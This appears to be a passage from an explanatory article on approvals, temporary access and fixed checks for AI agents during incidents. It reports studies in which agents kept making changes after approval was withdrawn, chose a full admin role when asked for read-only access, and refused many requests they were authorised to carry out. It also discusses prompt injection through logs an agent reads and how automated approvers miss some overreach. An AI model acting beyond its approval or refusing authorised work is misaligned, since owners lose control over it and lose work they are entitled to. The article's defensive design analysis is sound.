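An approval can become invalid between the time an agent reads it and the time the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about approval failures that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had since fixed. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the approval still worked. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did, such as running a command on a different machine.

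Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents notice such changes. Five models worked through tasks in which an owner withdrew approval, or changed something it depended on, before the agent finished. The prompt told the models to act only while the approval still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | The agent received a notice | The agent could check the status |
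|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

A notice helped every model, but the ability to check helped much less because most models rarely used it. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.

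Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the approval in the same indivisible step. The service must find one complete approval that covers exactly this action. It can't combine a live approval for an old version of a document with a withdrawn approval for the current one. If a different service holds the approvals, that service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, although the reservation may stay valid until it expires even if the approval is withdrawn.

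The shop's 15-minute session has both problems. Its IAM permissions don't depend on why the engineer approved it. If the engineer closes the incident after four minutes, the agent can keep reading for another eleven. The engineer may also have meant to approve only the lines around 2:10, but the session gives access to the whole log.

A small Lambda function, like the one that counts stuck orders, could fix most of this. The agent would send it a start and end time, and the function would check that the approval was still open and covered those times before searching the log itself.

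### Letting models decide, or only draft

The main argument for keeping language models out of access decisions is that an attacker may control what the models read. Dantuluri and Sundi reason that if a model decides who gets access, whoever hijacks the model gets access too. AWS likewise warns against relying on a model that reads the same untrusted text as the request, and allows a model's output only as an extra signal that is checked again by fixed rules.

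Models also misjudge authorisation, both by acting without it and by refusing when they have it. *SudoBench* (2026) gave them pairs of requests, one they should carry out and one they should refuse. Without information about who had authorised what, they got both right in 5.8% of pairs. In tests that labelled the source of each piece of text, they refused 91% of the requests they should have refused, but carried out only 58% of those they should have carried out.

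In Anthropic's experiment, an automated approver caught far more dangerous commands than people did, which supports the other side. The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the material the agent has read, so text in a log can't reach it directly. In one case inside Anthropic, it blocked an agent that had been asked to set up read-only billing access but had chosen a role with full administrative control.

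In the March tests, the approver missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It also allowed file reads without checking them, so it wouldn't have stopped an agent from reading a customer export.

A model can safely refuse requests or send them to a person, as long as it can't grant anything that the fixed rules forbid. If an attacker fools the model, the agent gets no more access than the rules already allowed, and a false alarm delays the task.

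Models are more useful before an incident than during one. After the certificate expired, a model could have prepared for the next incident by reading the order service's code, listing the services it depends on, and drafting a role for reading each service's log. It would make mistakes here too. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models left out access that a task needed and included access it didn't.

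Fixed checks can catch some of these errors. A program can reject any draft that allows access to secret values, uses `"*"` where AWS accepts a named resource, or goes outside a list of permitted logs. A test run can show which permissions are missing. But neither method detects access to a permitted log that the agent doesn't need, so an engineer still has to read the draft. They can do that during the day, with the list of dependencies at hand, instead of answering a message at 2:10.

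Parkinson and colleagues would use the record of temporary grants in a similar way. If the agent needs temporary access to the payment service's log in most investigations, the system proposes making that access permanent, and the owner decides. They warn that frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe, and that a series of reasonable additions can still add up to permission creep. The owner should therefore review the whole role each time, not just the proposed addition.
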